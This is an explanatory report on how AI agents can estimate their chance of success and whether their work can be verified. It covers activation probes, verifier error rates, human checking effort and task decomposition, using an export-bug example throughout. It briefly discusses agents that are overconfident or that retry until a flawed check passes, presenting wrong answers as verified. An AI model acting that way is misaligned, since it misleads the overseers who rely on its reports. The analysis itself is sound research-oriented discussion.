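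The weights $w$ come from training on questions that the model has already answered, with a label for whether it got each one right.

In *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (February 2026), Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues trained probes on several open models, including GPT-OSS-20B, a 20-billion-parameter OpenAI model with low, medium and high reasoning settings. For the main maths experiments, they counted a question as a success if the most common of the model's five answers was right. The largest training set held 6,000 problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics. On 5,000 new MATH problems, the probes for GPT-OSS-20B and two Qwen2.5-Math models reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.86. These scores are much higher than those for stated confidence on SWE-bench Pro, but a short maths problem is probably also easier to forecast than a repair across four files.

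The probes captured a kind of difficulty specific to the model. On problems from a school maths competition, they predicted difficulty ratings based on students' results with a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.87, and the model's own success rate with a rank correlation of 0.40 to 0.64. But the students' ratings were the poorer guide to whether GPT-OSS-20B would succeed. The model also wrote longer reasoning on problems that students found hard, even when it could solve them reliably, so a long chain of thought is not good evidence that a problem is beyond the model.

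Lugoloobi and colleagues report that probes become less accurate as a model reasons more. For GPT-OSS-20B, the average AUROC over three maths benchmarks fell from 0.78 at low reasoning effort to 0.64 at high. Much of this drop comes from AIME 2025, which has only 30 problems. The model solved 28 of them at high effort, so the probe's AUROC of 0.375 there is based on only two failures. AUROC did not drop on MATH. The fall from 0.79 to 0.69 on the school competition, which has nearly 3,000 test problems, is better evidence of a real but smaller decline.

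A probe's performance also depends on its training questions. With GPT-OSS-20B on the medium setting, a probe trained on grade-school word problems scored 0.54 on MATH, while one trained on MATH scored 0.85. The MATH probe transferred better, scoring 0.73 on the word problems. The researchers did not test whether a probe trained on maths works on code, so an operator who wanted one for export bugs should plan to collect graded coding tasks. The operator would also need access to the model's activations, which only the developer has if the model is closed.

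The researchers then used the probes to route each problem to one of two 7-billion-parameter models or one of the three settings of GPT-OSS-20B. Each problem went to the option with the highest $\hat{p} - \lambda c$, where $c$ is the option's average cost and $\lambda$ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, routing matched the high setting's 92% accuracy for about 70% less than its cost of $40. But the medium setting alone got 91.4% right for $11.78. With one value of $\lambda$, routing got 91.7% right for $10.35, about 12% less than the medium setting cost. Routing helped more on AIME 2025, where the medium setting solved 83% of the problems and the high setting 93%. It matched the high setting there for 37% less, although again on only 30 problems.

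### Sampling several short attempts

An agent can also make a few quick attempts at the task. If a reliable check can grade them, the share that pass is a direct estimate of the chance of success. The estimate is rough because five attempts at a task with a 70% success rate give a standard error of about 20 percentage points. Once an attempt passes, the agent has a solution and no longer needs the estimate.

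Without a check, the agent can only measure how often its attempts agree. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) cites research on human confidence which found that agreeing with oneself shows consistency rather than correctness. If a model misreads the bug report the same way in five attempts, the attempts can agree and still be wrong. Agreement is also hard to define for code, because two patches can differ in every line and fix the same bug. Measuring agreement is also expensive. When Lugoloobi and colleagues replaced their probes with agreement among five answers from every option, the total cost on MATH was about $78, nearly twice the cost of using the high setting for everything.

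Stopping attempts early saves compute, but on long tasks it may also remove the information needed to predict success. *Last Step Matters* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models in August 2026 on web research and expert-level questions, and recorded several measures of confidence after each step. At the end of a run, the model's stated confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85. Halfway through, no measure had an AUROC above 0.60, and 90% of the way through, all were still below 0.70.

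They attribute this to agents changing direction. On BrowseComp, a benchmark of facts that are hard to find on the web, 87% of runs included at least one change of direction, and the average was 8.5. Confidence before the last change mostly concerns a line of search that the agent later drops. In one run, an agent was looking for a former headmaster who had taught a Nobel laureate and later become an ambassador. Its confidence fell from 70% to 55% over four searches, and on the fifth step it opened the right man's Wikipedia page. A short attempt would have ended just before that step. The study is indirect evidence against short attempts, because it did not measure agreement between truncated runs. Agreement between eight complete runs had an AUROC of up to 0.86 on BrowseComp, while the confidence stated at the end of a single run scored above 0.90 for the same models.

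In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (October 2026), Hathidara trained an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to state its chance of eventual success at each step in simulated text environments. After training, the agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much worse at telling which of several attempts at the same task would fail. An agent deciding whether to begin a task mainly needs the ability to recognise tasks it is likely to fail.

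Hathidara also shows that pooling every step of an attempt into one score can overstate how well an agent predicts success in advance. In recorded runs, a predictor that used only the step number and output length matched or beat the trained agent's confidence in two of the three environments. Scoring only the first step's predictions avoids this problem.

For a large batch of similar tasks, trial runs can help predict a model's accuracy even if nobody knows the right answers. Ren and colleagues collected up to 1,000 predictions per dataset from each model and measured how widely its probabilities varied. This spread predicted accuracy better than any other measure they tried. It accounted for about 60% of the variation in GPT-4o's performance between datasets, and 27% of Llama 3.1 8B's. A model that gives nearly the same probability to every row has probably found little in the data to distinguish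 the rows.

### Using the task's features and past results

The time horizon is a forecast from a single feature, how long the task takes a person. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the task's wording instead, training simple predictors on the words in each question. On maths, these predictors had an AUROC between 0.58 and 0.72, usually well below the probes. On coding problems they reached up to 0.86, compared with 0.91 for the best probe. The probes scored highest on code for small models that failed about 85% of the problems. For GPT-OSS-20B, which solved nearly 80%, even the probe scored only about 0.7.

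A model's graded history can give a more specific forecast. The method of Zhang and colleagues keeps a record of past tasks, each with the model's stated confidence, the outcome and a short lesson the model wrote after seeing the outcome. For a new task, it finds the 50 most similar cases in which the model was about equally confident and calculates how often the model was right. It then prompts the model with those cases to get a revised estimate, and averages that estimate with the calculated success rate. If a model gives 90% confidence on the kind of task it usually gets right 60% of the time, the record pulls the estimate down towards 60%.

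In a September 2026 test on four models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, the method ranked successes above failures at least as well as agreement among ten samples did in 23 of 24 comparisons, and it required about a tenth as much generation. However, the model states its initial confidence after producing an answer, so these results do not show how well the method would work before an attempt. An agent that has not started could still look up its success rate on similar bug reports.

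How well that works depends on what counts as similar. Ren and colleagues found that a model's accuracy on some columns of a dataset poorly predicted its accuracy on another column of the same dataset. For GPT-4o mini, differences between datasets explained only 19% of the variation in performance across all 316 prediction tasks. The figure rose to 53% after they adjusted for how predictable each column was, so the model was stronger in some subjects than others, but the difficulty of the individual task usually mattered more. Zhang and colleagues reduce this problem by using graded outcomes to adjust their measure of similarity, so that tasks that fail for the same reasons count as more similar than tasks that only share a topic. For the export bug, a past failure to fix another intermittent fault may be more relevant than a past success at adding a column to the export.

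Capability profiles extend the idea to tasks that resemble nothing in the record. Instead of one success rate, a profile gives a model a separate score for each of several skills. Many use item response theory, a method from educational testing. In its usual form,

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \cdot \theta - b)}}$$

where $\theta$ lists the model's skills, $a$ lists how much the task depends on each of them, and $b$ is the task's overall difficulty. Past results determine $\theta$. For an unseen task, a second model has to estimate $a$ and $b$ from the description. The weak point is that a two-line bug report may give no hint that the fault involves two processes writing to one file.

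In the routing experiment, Lugoloobi and colleagues compared their probes with a router of this kind that Song and colleagues published in 2025. That router sent 94% of the MATH problems to the most expensive option, so it saved almost nothing. It also sent 78% of the grade-school problems there, even though a cheap model was already the most accurate on them. This is a single comparison by researchers with a competing method, and it is stronger evidence about that router than about profiles in general.

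### Forecasting with a reasoning model

A reasoning model asked for its chance of writing a Python function correctly can write the whole function in its hidden chain of thought and inspect it before stating a percentage. By then the model has already made the attempt it was supposed to predict, and the operator has paid for it. Barkan and colleagues therefore turned reasoning off in their first two experiments, so those results describe the newer models in a mode that few people would choose for hard problems. They could leave reasoning on for SWE-bench Verified, because a model can't learn what is in a repository by thinking about it.

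A probe avoids the overlap by reading the activations before the reasoning starts. But it then has to predict the result of a long computation that has not happened, which may be why the scores on the school competition fell as GPT-OSS-20B reasoned more.

For short questions, the overlap between predicting success and attempting the task does little harm, because the model can work out an answer and then decide whether to give it. On longer tasks, it is more practical to treat the attempt as starting at the first step that takes a lot of resources or is hard to undo. The forecasting agents of Kaddour and colleagues stopped short of that point, since they could search the code and its history but could not change or run anything.

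Working further towards a solution doesn't always improve the forecast. The same models ranked tasks slightly worse after reading a finished patch than before any work began, although the differences weren't statistically significant. In one case, an agent asked to add a dark-mode option to a web browser gave itself a 45% chance of success because it wasn't sure of the exact setting name the browser engine expected. Another agent on the same model put the chance at 82% after reading a plausible patch, but the patch failed. A reasoning model that drafts a solution before stating its confidence may become overconfident in the same way, so it makes sense to record an estimate both before and after the draft.

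## Estimating in advance whether an answer can be verified

Two tasks can have the same chance of success but differ in whether anyone could recognise a failure. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of fixing an export bug and a 70% chance of giving good advice on whether to rewrite the whole export module. A test can check the fix by running the export and counting the rows in the file. But nobody can both carry out the rewrite and skip it to compare the results, so bad advice might go unnoticed for years. The agent therefore has more reason to attempt the fix than to give the advice.

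The agent therefore also needs to forecast the task's verifiability, meaning how accurately a verifier can check the output and how many resources that takes. A verifier is anything that checks whether an output is correct, such as a test suite, a proof checker, a model or a person.

The two forecasts often agree. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the progress of open models in mathematics to reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. Models are therefore likely to be strongest where good checks exist, a tendency that Jason Wei named the "verifier's law" in a 2025 post. But there are clear exceptions. For example, a language model has almost no chance of factoring a 600-digit product of two large primes, yet anyone with a computer can check a proposed answer by multiplying.

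### Five questions to ask before starting

An agent can estimate verifiability by asking five questions about the task. The table answers them for the two examples.

| Question | Fixing the export bug | Advising on a rewrite |
|---|---|---|
| Does an executable test or proof checker exist? | Not yet, but the agent can write a test that counts the exported rows | No |
| Can someone write the acceptance criteria now? | Yes: every row in the database appears in the file | Only vaguely, such as "easier to maintain" |
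| What does a check cost? | A few seconds per run, but possibly many runs | Hours of a senior engineer's time |
| How often has this verifier erred on similar tasks? | Past patches that passed and later failed give an estimate | Unknown, because nobody sees how the other choice would have gone |
| Will errors surface in time to undo them? | Yes, if the original data still exists | Probably not |

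An existing test suite may be useless for the task. The old tests presumably passed while the export was dropping rows, so passing them again is weak evidence that a new patch fixes the problem. A better test fails on the current code and passes after the repair. If the agent writes that test itself, it can build the same misunderstanding into both the test and the patch.

Criteria written before the work starts are harder to change to fit the result. They also help a client who can't judge the result directly. In *DelegateEval*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) give the example of code that works but has broken an existing function. They propose a framework for setting requirements in advance and collecting independent evidence that the delivered work meets them, but they have not yet tested it.

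The cost of a check and its error rate depend on each other, and for the export bug the agent can calculate both before it edits anything. The user said that the export "sometimes" drops the last row. If this happens in 5% of exports, a useless patch passes a single test run 95% of the time and passes 20 runs in a row 36% of the time. Getting that below 5% takes 59 clean runs. If the row disappears in only 1% of exports, it takes 299. (These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the fault appears only under heavy load, a thousand runs on an idle machine may never trigger it.)

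The last question is what happens if the check is wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists verifiability and reversibility as separate properties of a task. Drafting an email is reversible, but sending it, executing a trade or deleting a database is not. A task can be easy to verify and still dangerous if the evidence arrives only afterwards, as with the wrong bills.

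### How far to trust an accepted answer

The success forecast and the verifier's error rates together determine how much an accepted answer is worth. Let $p$ be the chance that the answer is correct before anyone checks it. The verifier accepts a share $a$ of correct answers and a share $f$ of wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{accepted}) = \frac{pa}{pa + (1-p)f}$$

Suppose a verifier accepts 90% of correct answers and 20% of wrong ones. If it checks 1,000 answers from tasks that the model gets right 70% of the time, it accepts 630 of the 700 correct answers and 60 of the 300 wrong ones, so 91% of the answers it accepts are correct. If it checks 1,000 answers from harder tasks that the model gets right 30% of the time, it accepts 270 correct answers and 140 wrong ones, so only 66% of the answers it accepts are correct.

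The check multiplies the odds that an answer is right by the same factor in both cases. It raises the probability more on the harder tasks, from 30% to 66%, than on the easier ones, from 70% to 91%. But an operator who needs at least 90% of accepted answers to be right can rely on this verifier only for the easier tasks. To reach 91% on the harder ones, the verifier would have to accept fewer than 4% of wrong answers.

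When a check accepts an answer, the odds that the answer is correct are multiplied by $a/f$, where $a$ is the share of correct answers that pass and $f$ is the share of wrong answers that pass. With $a$ at 90% and $f$ at 20%, this factor is 4.5. Cutting $f$ to 10% doubles it to 9, while raising $a$ to 100% only increases it to 5. An operator who wants to trust accepted answers should therefore focus on letting fewer wrong answers pass. Rejecting correct answers mainly wastes effort, since the agent has to redo the work or pass it on.

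Retrying until an answer passes makes false acceptance more likely on tasks that the agent can't do at all. If every attempt is wrong and the verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 89%, assuming the verdicts are independent. The agent then presents a wrong answer as verified. An agent that plans to retry should estimate the chance of false acceptance across all its attempts.

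The error rates are estimates, and $f$ is the harder one to measure because measuring it requires known wrong answers. Suppose a verifier has correctly rejected all 20 wrong patches in its record. Its actual false acceptance rate could still be as high as about 14%, the 95% upper confidence bound. At that rate, only about 74% of accepted answers on the harder tasks would be correct.

### How difficulty and model strength change a verifier's errors

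So far the calculation has used the same error rates for easy and hard tasks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, September 2025) tested whether this holds when one language model checks another's work. The study used 14 open models with between 2 and 72 billion parameters, plus GPT-4o. All 15 models both solved and checked problems, which included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 in verbal reasoning. The verifier received the problem and a solution, but not the right answer. It wrote out its reasoning, then judged the solution correct or incorrect.

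As problems became harder, verifiers rejected more of the correct solutions, while the share of wrong solutions they caught showed no clear trend. A verifier often solves the problem itself and compares the answers, so it may reject a correct solution when its own answer is wrong. In 39% of the wrongful rejections on the harder problems, the verifier had made this kind of mistake.

Whether a verifier caught wrong solutions depended more on the model that wrote them. Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the wrong maths solutions from Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B, a much stronger solver. Weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make arithmetic errors, while stronger models more often missed a case early on and then reasoned consistently from the mistake. This left less for a verifier to notice.

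This changes how likely an accepted solution is to be correct. Suppose that Qwen2.5-72B accepts 95% of correct solutions from either model and that 70% of each model's solutions are correct before the check. Accepted solutions from Llama-3.1-8B would be correct 87% of the time, and those from Qwen3-32B only 73%. Qwen3-32B, the stronger model, could still be the better choice, because more of its solutions are correct before any check. If that share is 90%, its accepted solutions are correct 91% of the time, and the check has added only about one percentage point.

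An operator who moves from a weaker to a stronger model should therefore measure the false acceptance rate again, because the old model's rate probably makes the check look better than it is. The percentages themselves from Zhou and colleagues won't carry over, since the solvers and verifiers of late 2026 are much stronger than the ones they used.

A stronger verifier helped most on problems of medium difficulty, where a model's ability to solve problems correlated with its ability to check them at above 0.9. On hard maths problems, balanced accuracy (the average of the share of correct solutions accepted and the share of wrong ones rejected) levelled off at about 65%, where 50% is chance. On hard verbal reasoning problems, it fell below chance. On the easiest and hardest problems, GPT-4o was little more useful as a verifier than Qwen2.5-7B, and neither improved the results much.

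A good verifier can partly make up for a weak solver. On fairly easy maths problems, Gemma2-27B beat Gemma2-9B by 10.3 percentage points, but the gap shrank to 2.5 points when GPT-4o filtered both models' solutions. In a related test, GPT-4o used an average of 482 tokens to solve a problem and 193 to check a solution by the small model Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was almost the same, at 95.2% when GPT-4o solved the problems and 95.4% when it checked Qwen3-4B's solutions.

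### Forecasting the verifier's errors

The main difficulty measure in this study required the right answers, but Zhou and colleagues also tried one that an agent could use in advance. They drew eight solutions to each problem from Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, and measured how widely the final answers differed. If $p_j$ is the share of the $K$ samples that gave answer $j$, the difficulty score is

$$\frac{-\sum_j p_j \log p_j}{\log K}$$

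The score is 0 if all eight answers agree and 1 if all eight differ. If five samples give one answer, two another and one a third, it is 0.43. The effects of difficulty on verification looked the same with this score as with the measure based on right answers.

The score predicts difficulty, not verifiability. A high score means that the verifier may reject a correct answer. The score is little help in predicting whether the verifier will accept a wrong answer, because that did not depend consistently on difficulty. To estimate that risk, the agent needs a record of how this verifier has handled wrong answers from the same model.

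Zhou and colleagues tested using such a record to choose between models. They split the problems at each difficulty level in half, measured the verifier's balanced accuracy on one half and picked the solver whose solutions it judged most accurately. With Qwen3-32B as the verifier, they picked the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma2 for easy problems, the 9-billion version for medium ones and the 27-billion version for hard ones. On the other half of the problems, these choices gave a good balance of accuracy and cost. The same measurement indicated when GPT-4o was worth its extra cost as a verifier.

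Neither method trains a model to predict verifiability from the task description. In principle, a developer could train one the way they would train a probe that predicts success, by labelling past tasks with whether the verifier's verdict was right. The labels would be scarce for the tasks that matter most, because a team rarely learns that a verdict on hard-to-check work was wrong.

### Whether checking is easier than solving

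People who plan to rely on a verifier often assume that checking an answer is easier than producing one. Researchers call this difference a "generation-verification gap", but the phrase has two meanings. The first is how much better a model is at judging answers than at producing them, so a large gap is useful. The second is the shortfall between the answers a model can produce and the answers its verifier can pick out. For example, if a model writes ten patches for each bug, and at least one is correct for 80% of bugs but the verifier selects a correct one for only 60%, the gap in the second sense is 20 points. The rest of this discussion uses the first meaning.

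*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) divides gaps in the first sense into three kinds. A computational gap exists when a solution is hard to find but easy to confirm, as in factoring. A factual gap is the difference between recalling a name and recognising it. An aesthetic gap exists when someone can recognise great prose but can't write it, although nobody can measure the quality of the prose objectively.

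The computational gap between finding an answer and checking it does not hold for every problem. The usual argument for the gap comes from NP, which is roughly the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are hard to solve, though nobody has proved it. But this argument covers only problems whose solutions are easy to check by definition. Outside NP, checking can be harder than solving. For example, writing a program that eventually stops is trivial, but no general procedure can tell for every program whether it will stop.

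One reply is that the agent can choose which program to write. If it uses only loops that run a fixed number of times, anyone can see that the program stops. Similarly, an agent might be able to fix the export bug by letting only one process write to the file, which a reviewer could confirm in a minute, instead of rewriting the code that coordinates two processes, which would be hard to check. Verifiability therefore depends partly on the form of the answer, and an agent that expects a weak check can look for a solution that is easier to verify.

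Mathematical proofs are a demanding test because a correct conclusion does not show that the argument is sound. In October 2025, Pandit and colleagues released a benchmark of 200 solutions to recent olympiad problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. Human experts spent more than 500 hours grading all 1,860 steps. They counted a step as wrong if it contained a mistake, relied on an earlier mistake or lacked a sufficient justification. They graded 58% of the steps as correct.

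The researchers then had 29 models grade the same steps. The weaker models accepted nearly everything. The averages that Pandit and colleagues report imply that GPT-4.1 accepted about 98% of correct steps and 86% of wrong ones. As a result, 61% of the steps it accepted were correct, compared with 58% of all steps. That share was about 71% for Claude Sonnet 4 and at least 86% for GPT-5, the best verifier.

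A typical error was to accept a claim that the solution had only partly proved. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general result after proving it for only one input. The human graders rejected the step, but the open model Seed-OSS-36B accepted it without mentioning the gap.

Raising gpt-oss-120B's reasoning effort from low to high increased its score for grading proof steps from 61 to 75 out of 100. Taking a majority vote among up to 16 quick judgments from gpt-oss-20B brought almost no improvement. Checking a proof is sequential work, so an operator who wants a better check should use one careful pass rather than many quick ones.

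Pandit and colleagues also compared checking with solving by having GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. On nearly every problem, each model graded a larger share of the steps correctly than it had written correctly. They conclude that checking tends to be easier than solving.

However, a verifier needs little skill to beat the solver in this comparison. If it accepts every step, its grading accuracy equals the solver's accuracy, so it comes out ahead if it rejects even slightly more wrong steps than correct ones. Grading is also a choice between two labels, so random guessing would be right half the time, but it wouldn't produce a proof. The result does show that these models had some ability to find their own errors, but not that they could certify a whole proof more reliably than they could write one.

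Checking a factual answer can be easier than producing one, even without a reference book. Davidson and colleagues found that models can recognise facts they can't yet recall. They trained eight open models, with between 3 and 14 billion parameters, on invented facts such as the name of a cure for an imaginary disease. All of them learned to judge proposed answers before they could produce the answers themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, the ability to judge answers also lasted longer than the ability to recall them.

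Tests of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 models on real facts from 2002 to 2024 gave similar results. The models could neither produce nor verify the most obscure facts. They could verify but not produce facts with somewhat more coverage in the training data, and they could do both when coverage was high enough. They could do both for share prices from earlier years than for basketball scores, but never fully reached that point for winning lottery numbers.

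This makes an agent's self-checks least useful where it most needs help, on obscure facts such as the buffering rules of a little-known library. Self-checks are also weak on facts that have changed. After Davidson and colleagues replaced an invented fact with a new version, the open models gave the new answer when asked but confirmed both the old and the new one as correct. An agent that checks an old configuration setting from memory could approve it for the same reason. If documentation exists, looking up the answer is a better check than asking the model that wrote it.

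### Whether anyone will check

An output may be easy to check and still go unchecked, because the person responsible has other uses for their time. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this choice. A person can do a task themselves, delegate it to an AI system and use the output unchecked, or delegate it and spend effort checking the output. If they find an error, they redo the task themselves.

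In the paper's main example, a success is worth 8 to the person and a failure costs 6. The person succeeds 75% of the time and the AI system 65% of the time, at no cost. Checking effort $s$ ranges from 0 to 1 and costs $s$. It finds a share of the AI system's errors equal to

$$\phi(s) = 1 - \frac{1}{1 + 2\alpha s}$$

where $\alpha$ is the person's skill at checking. Effort has diminishing returns, and someone with more skill finds more errors for the same effort.

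Suppose a person can do the task by hand, with 0.5 deducted from the payoff for doing so. Working by hand is then worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 0.5 = 4.0 on average, while using the AI output unchecked is worth 0.65 × 8 − 0.35 × 6 = 3.1. If the person's skill at checking is 0.55, delegating with the best amount of checking is worth 3.94, so they work by hand. At a skill of 0.60 it is worth 4.02, so they delegate every task and put about 0.87 into checking each one. They switch at a skill of about 0.59, and there is no range of skill where they delegate and check only a little.

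The table shows how the best choice varies with the cost of manual work and the person's skill.

| Cost by hand | Skill at checking | Best choice for the person | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.55 | Do it by hand | 75% |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | Delegate, with checking effort of 0.87 | 78% |
| 1.3 | 0.10 | Do it by hand | 75% |
| 1.5 | 0.10 | Delegate without checking | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.50 | Delegate, with checking effort of 0.77 | 76% |

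The third and fourth rows show the other jump. When the cost of manual work rises slightly above 1.4, someone who is bad at checking switches directly from doing everything by hand to using everything unchecked, and the failure rate rises from 25% to 35%. The person has calculated correctly, because they value the time saved more than avoiding the extra failures. An employer or customer who bears more of the consequences of failure would disagree with that trade-off.

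A more accurate AI system can lower a person's success rate. For example, a person with a manual cost of 1.0 and a checking skill of 0.10 works by hand when the AI system is right 65% of the time. If the system is right 70% of the time, unchecked delegation is worth 3.8 to them and manual work is worth 3.5, so they delegate without checking, and their success rate falls from 75% to 70%.

Huang and colleagues chose these numbers to make the jumps visible, so the thresholds are not predictions about real workplaces. The sharp switch to delegation also depends on assuming that each additional delegated task is worth the same. When they added a rising penalty for delegating more of the work, some people delegated only part of it and the switch became gradual. They also assume that checkers never reject a correct output, but Zhou and colleagues found that AI verifiers often do so on hard problems.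 These wrong rejections would make checking less worthwhile.

The paper also applies the model to data on one clinician reading medical images with and without a diagnostic AI system. The clinician was right in 45% of cases alone and 39% with the system, while the system alone was right in 37%. Using the system cut the clinician's time by about a third. According to the model, the clinician caught only 9% of the system's errors. With 38 cases, however, the difference between the system alone and the clinician using it is a single case. Huang and colleagues present this as an illustration of how to fit the model, not as a test of it.

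For the export bug, the agent should therefore predict the check its patch will probably get, rather than the best check possible. A maintainer who knows the export code may review the patch carefully, while one who inherited the code last month may approve whatever passes the tests. If the agent expects the second kind of maintainer, it should base its calculation on the error rates of the tests alone. It could also make review easier by supplying a small patch, a command that reproduces the bug and a short account of what it did not test.

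### Splitting a task until each part can be checked

If a task as a whole is hard to verify, an agent may be able to divide it into parts that are easier to verify. In February 2026, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a rule for this called contract-first decomposition. Under the rule, an agent may delegate a subtask only if someone can check the result precisely. If the result would be too subjective, costly or complex to check, the agent keeps splitting the subtask until every part matches an available check, such as a unit test or a formal proof. Before the work starts, the agent and whoever takes on the subtask agree on how they will verify the result.

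"Make the export reliable" is too vague to delegate under this rule. The agent could split it into a test that reproduces the missing row, a patch that passes the test 59 times in a row, and a check that the other two exports still produce the same files. A program can confirm the result of each part. Writing the checks first also helps the agent find out early which parts can't be checked this way.

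The rule is a design proposal rather than an experimental finding. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that negotiating, specifying and verifying a subtask can take more effort than the subtask is worth, and they suggest that an agent do short, routine and low-stakes work itself.

Some tasks also remain hard to verify however finely they are split. If an agent divides the design of a compelling logo into shape, colour and lettering, each part is still a matter of taste. For subjective work, Tomašev and colleagues expect a person to supply the standard and give feedback over several rounds. Similarly, an agent advising on whether to rewrite the export module can verify how many bugs the module has had and how long each took to fix, but whether the rewrite is worth six months of work remains a judgment.

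A more serious problem is that correct parts can still produce a wrong result when combined. Suppose one subtask is a function that counts the rows in a table, by contract excluding the header, and another is a function that writes the first $n$ lines of the table to a file, by contract including the header. Both functions pass their tests. But when the count is used as $n$, the file contains the header and every row except the last, which is the fault the user reported.

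To prevent this, the contracts have to cover how the parts fit together, and someone has to check the combined result. This check is easy for the export bug, because a test can compare the finished file with the database. But that means the whole task was checkable from the start, so splitting it mainly helps to locate errors. Without such a test, correct parts guarantee a correct whole only if there is a sound argument that they do. A formal proof provides one, since a proof checker confirms that each step follows from earlier ones and that the last step is the theorem. Most plans for splitting up a software project include no such argument, so an agent should separately estimate how verifiable the combined result is, even if every part has its own test.

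## Breaking the task into parts

An agent may split a task to make the work easier to check, or because it is more likely to get the parts right than the whole. The second reason holds only if the agent can also find a good split and combine the results.

### The steps of a decomposition

An agent first decides whether to split the task. If it does, it proposes subtasks and notes which ones need results from others. It then solves each subtask, combines the results and fixes any mistakes it finds. A subtask that is still too hard can go through the same process.

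Hernández-Gutiérrez, Nikitin and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Decomposition with Dependencies for Generic Divide-and-Conquer Reasoning*, built this loop around Llama 3 70B, a Meta model from 2024. They use one prompt to have the model either list subproblems or reply that the problem is small enough to solve directly. Each subproblem has a label that later subproblems can use to refer to its result. For the export bug, P-1 might reproduce the fault and P-2 might list the changes made in March. P-3 would then write the fix using both results, and P-4 would turn the reproduction into a permanent test. P-1 and P-2 don't depend on each other, so they can run at the same time.

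The prompt for combining the results contains the original problem, the subproblems and their solutions, and it lets the model correct any mistakes it finds. This helped when the model wrote a label incorrectly and produced a subproblem such as "reverse the following list" with no list. The model then sometimes ignored the useless solution and solved the original problem directly.

A person can also divide the task in advance. The survey *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) says this suits work with a known process, such as designing, coding, reviewing and testing software. The model doesn't have to plan, and the designer can add steps that check for its known weaknesses. But a fixed plan can't adapt to an unusual task, while a model's own plan may skip a necessary step or add an irrelevant one. As a compromise, many systems have a person write the outline and a model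 fill in the details.

Suppose the agent splits the task correctly with probability $d$, combines the results correctly with probability $c$, and solves subtask $i$ with probability $u_i$. If it repairs nothing, then

$$P(\text{success}) = d \cdot c \cdot u_1 u_2 \cdots u_w$$

for $w$ subtasks. With four subtasks, and 98% each for splitting and combining, every subtask would have to succeed about 97% of the time to reach the 85% that the earlier cost comparison assumed for the export bug.

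Hernández-Gutiérrez and colleagues derive two conditions that must hold for splitting to beat a direct attempt. The product $d \cdot c$ must exceed the chance of solving the whole task directly, and every subtask must be easier for the model than the whole. The second condition rules out many plausible plans. If nearly all the difficulty of the export bug lies in finding the cause, and "find the cause" is one of the plan's four subtasks, that subtask is hardly easier than the whole task.

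### Splitting in advance or after a failure

An agent can wait to split a task until it runs into difficulty, a method introduced in *ADaPT* (Prasad, Koller and colleagues, 2023). A planner then proposes subtasks, the model carrying out the task attempts each one, and the planner splits any that are still too hard. Easy tasks therefore stay whole, and a stronger model needs fewer splits than a weaker one on the same task. With 2023 models, this method beat earlier ones by up to 28 percentage points on simulated household tasks, 27 on online shopping and 33 on crafting items in a text game.

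In the earlier comparison for the export bug, splitting the task at once had an expected loss of 12.9 with the check in place. Suppose the agent instead attempts the fix first and splits the task only if the check rejects the patch. If splitting then succeeds in 60% of those cases, the expected loss is 12.7, so the order hardly matters with these numbers. Attempting the fix first is better only if that success rate is above about 58%.

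The check matters more, because without it the agent has no reliable signal that it should split the task. The agent's own assessment of its progress is a poor substitute, since Barkan and colleagues found that models were overconfident during coding tasks. Waiting for an attempt to fail before splitting the task is also unsuitable when failure does damage. If the fix involves rewriting customer records, the agent should plan the stages before it changes any records.

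### How errors accumulate

If an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, never corrects a mistake and needs every step to be right, it completes $s$ steps with probability $p^s$. At 99% per step, its chance of success is 37% for 100 steps, as noted earlier, and about 0.004% for 1,000. To complete 1,000 steps 90% of the time, it would have to make at most about one error per 9,500 steps.

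Splitting a task into separate calls helps if the model makes fewer mistakes when it sees only what a step requires, or if a check can catch an error before the next step builds on it. Otherwise, a thousand calls that each make one decision with 99% accuracy fail as often as one long call that makes the same thousand decisions with the same accuracy.

Checking each step can greatly improve the chance of completing a long task, even if the check misses some errors. Suppose a check catches 90% of wrong steps and never rejects a correct one, and the agent redoes each rejected step. The chance of completing 1,000 steps rises from 0.004% to about 36%. With a check that catches 99%, it rises to about 90%. If the check ran only at the end, it would reject almost every attempt, and the agent would need about 23,000 complete attempts on average to get one right.

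### Completing a million steps with voting

Many tasks have no such check, but an agent can compare several answers to the same step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, November 2025) describes a system called MAKER that used this idea to complete a task of more than a million steps without a mistake.

The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models given the whole puzzle in 2025 rarely solved it with more than five or six disks, which take 31 and 63 moves.

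MAKER uses a separate model call for every move. Each prompt contains a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model, GPT-4.1 mini, replies with the next move and the resulting position, both of which go into the next prompt. The prompt doesn't include the rest of the history.

For each disk move, MAKER collects answers until one has $k$ more votes than any other. It discards answers that are longer than about 750 tokens or in the wrong format, and generates new ones. Long answers were wrong about 10% of the time, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones.

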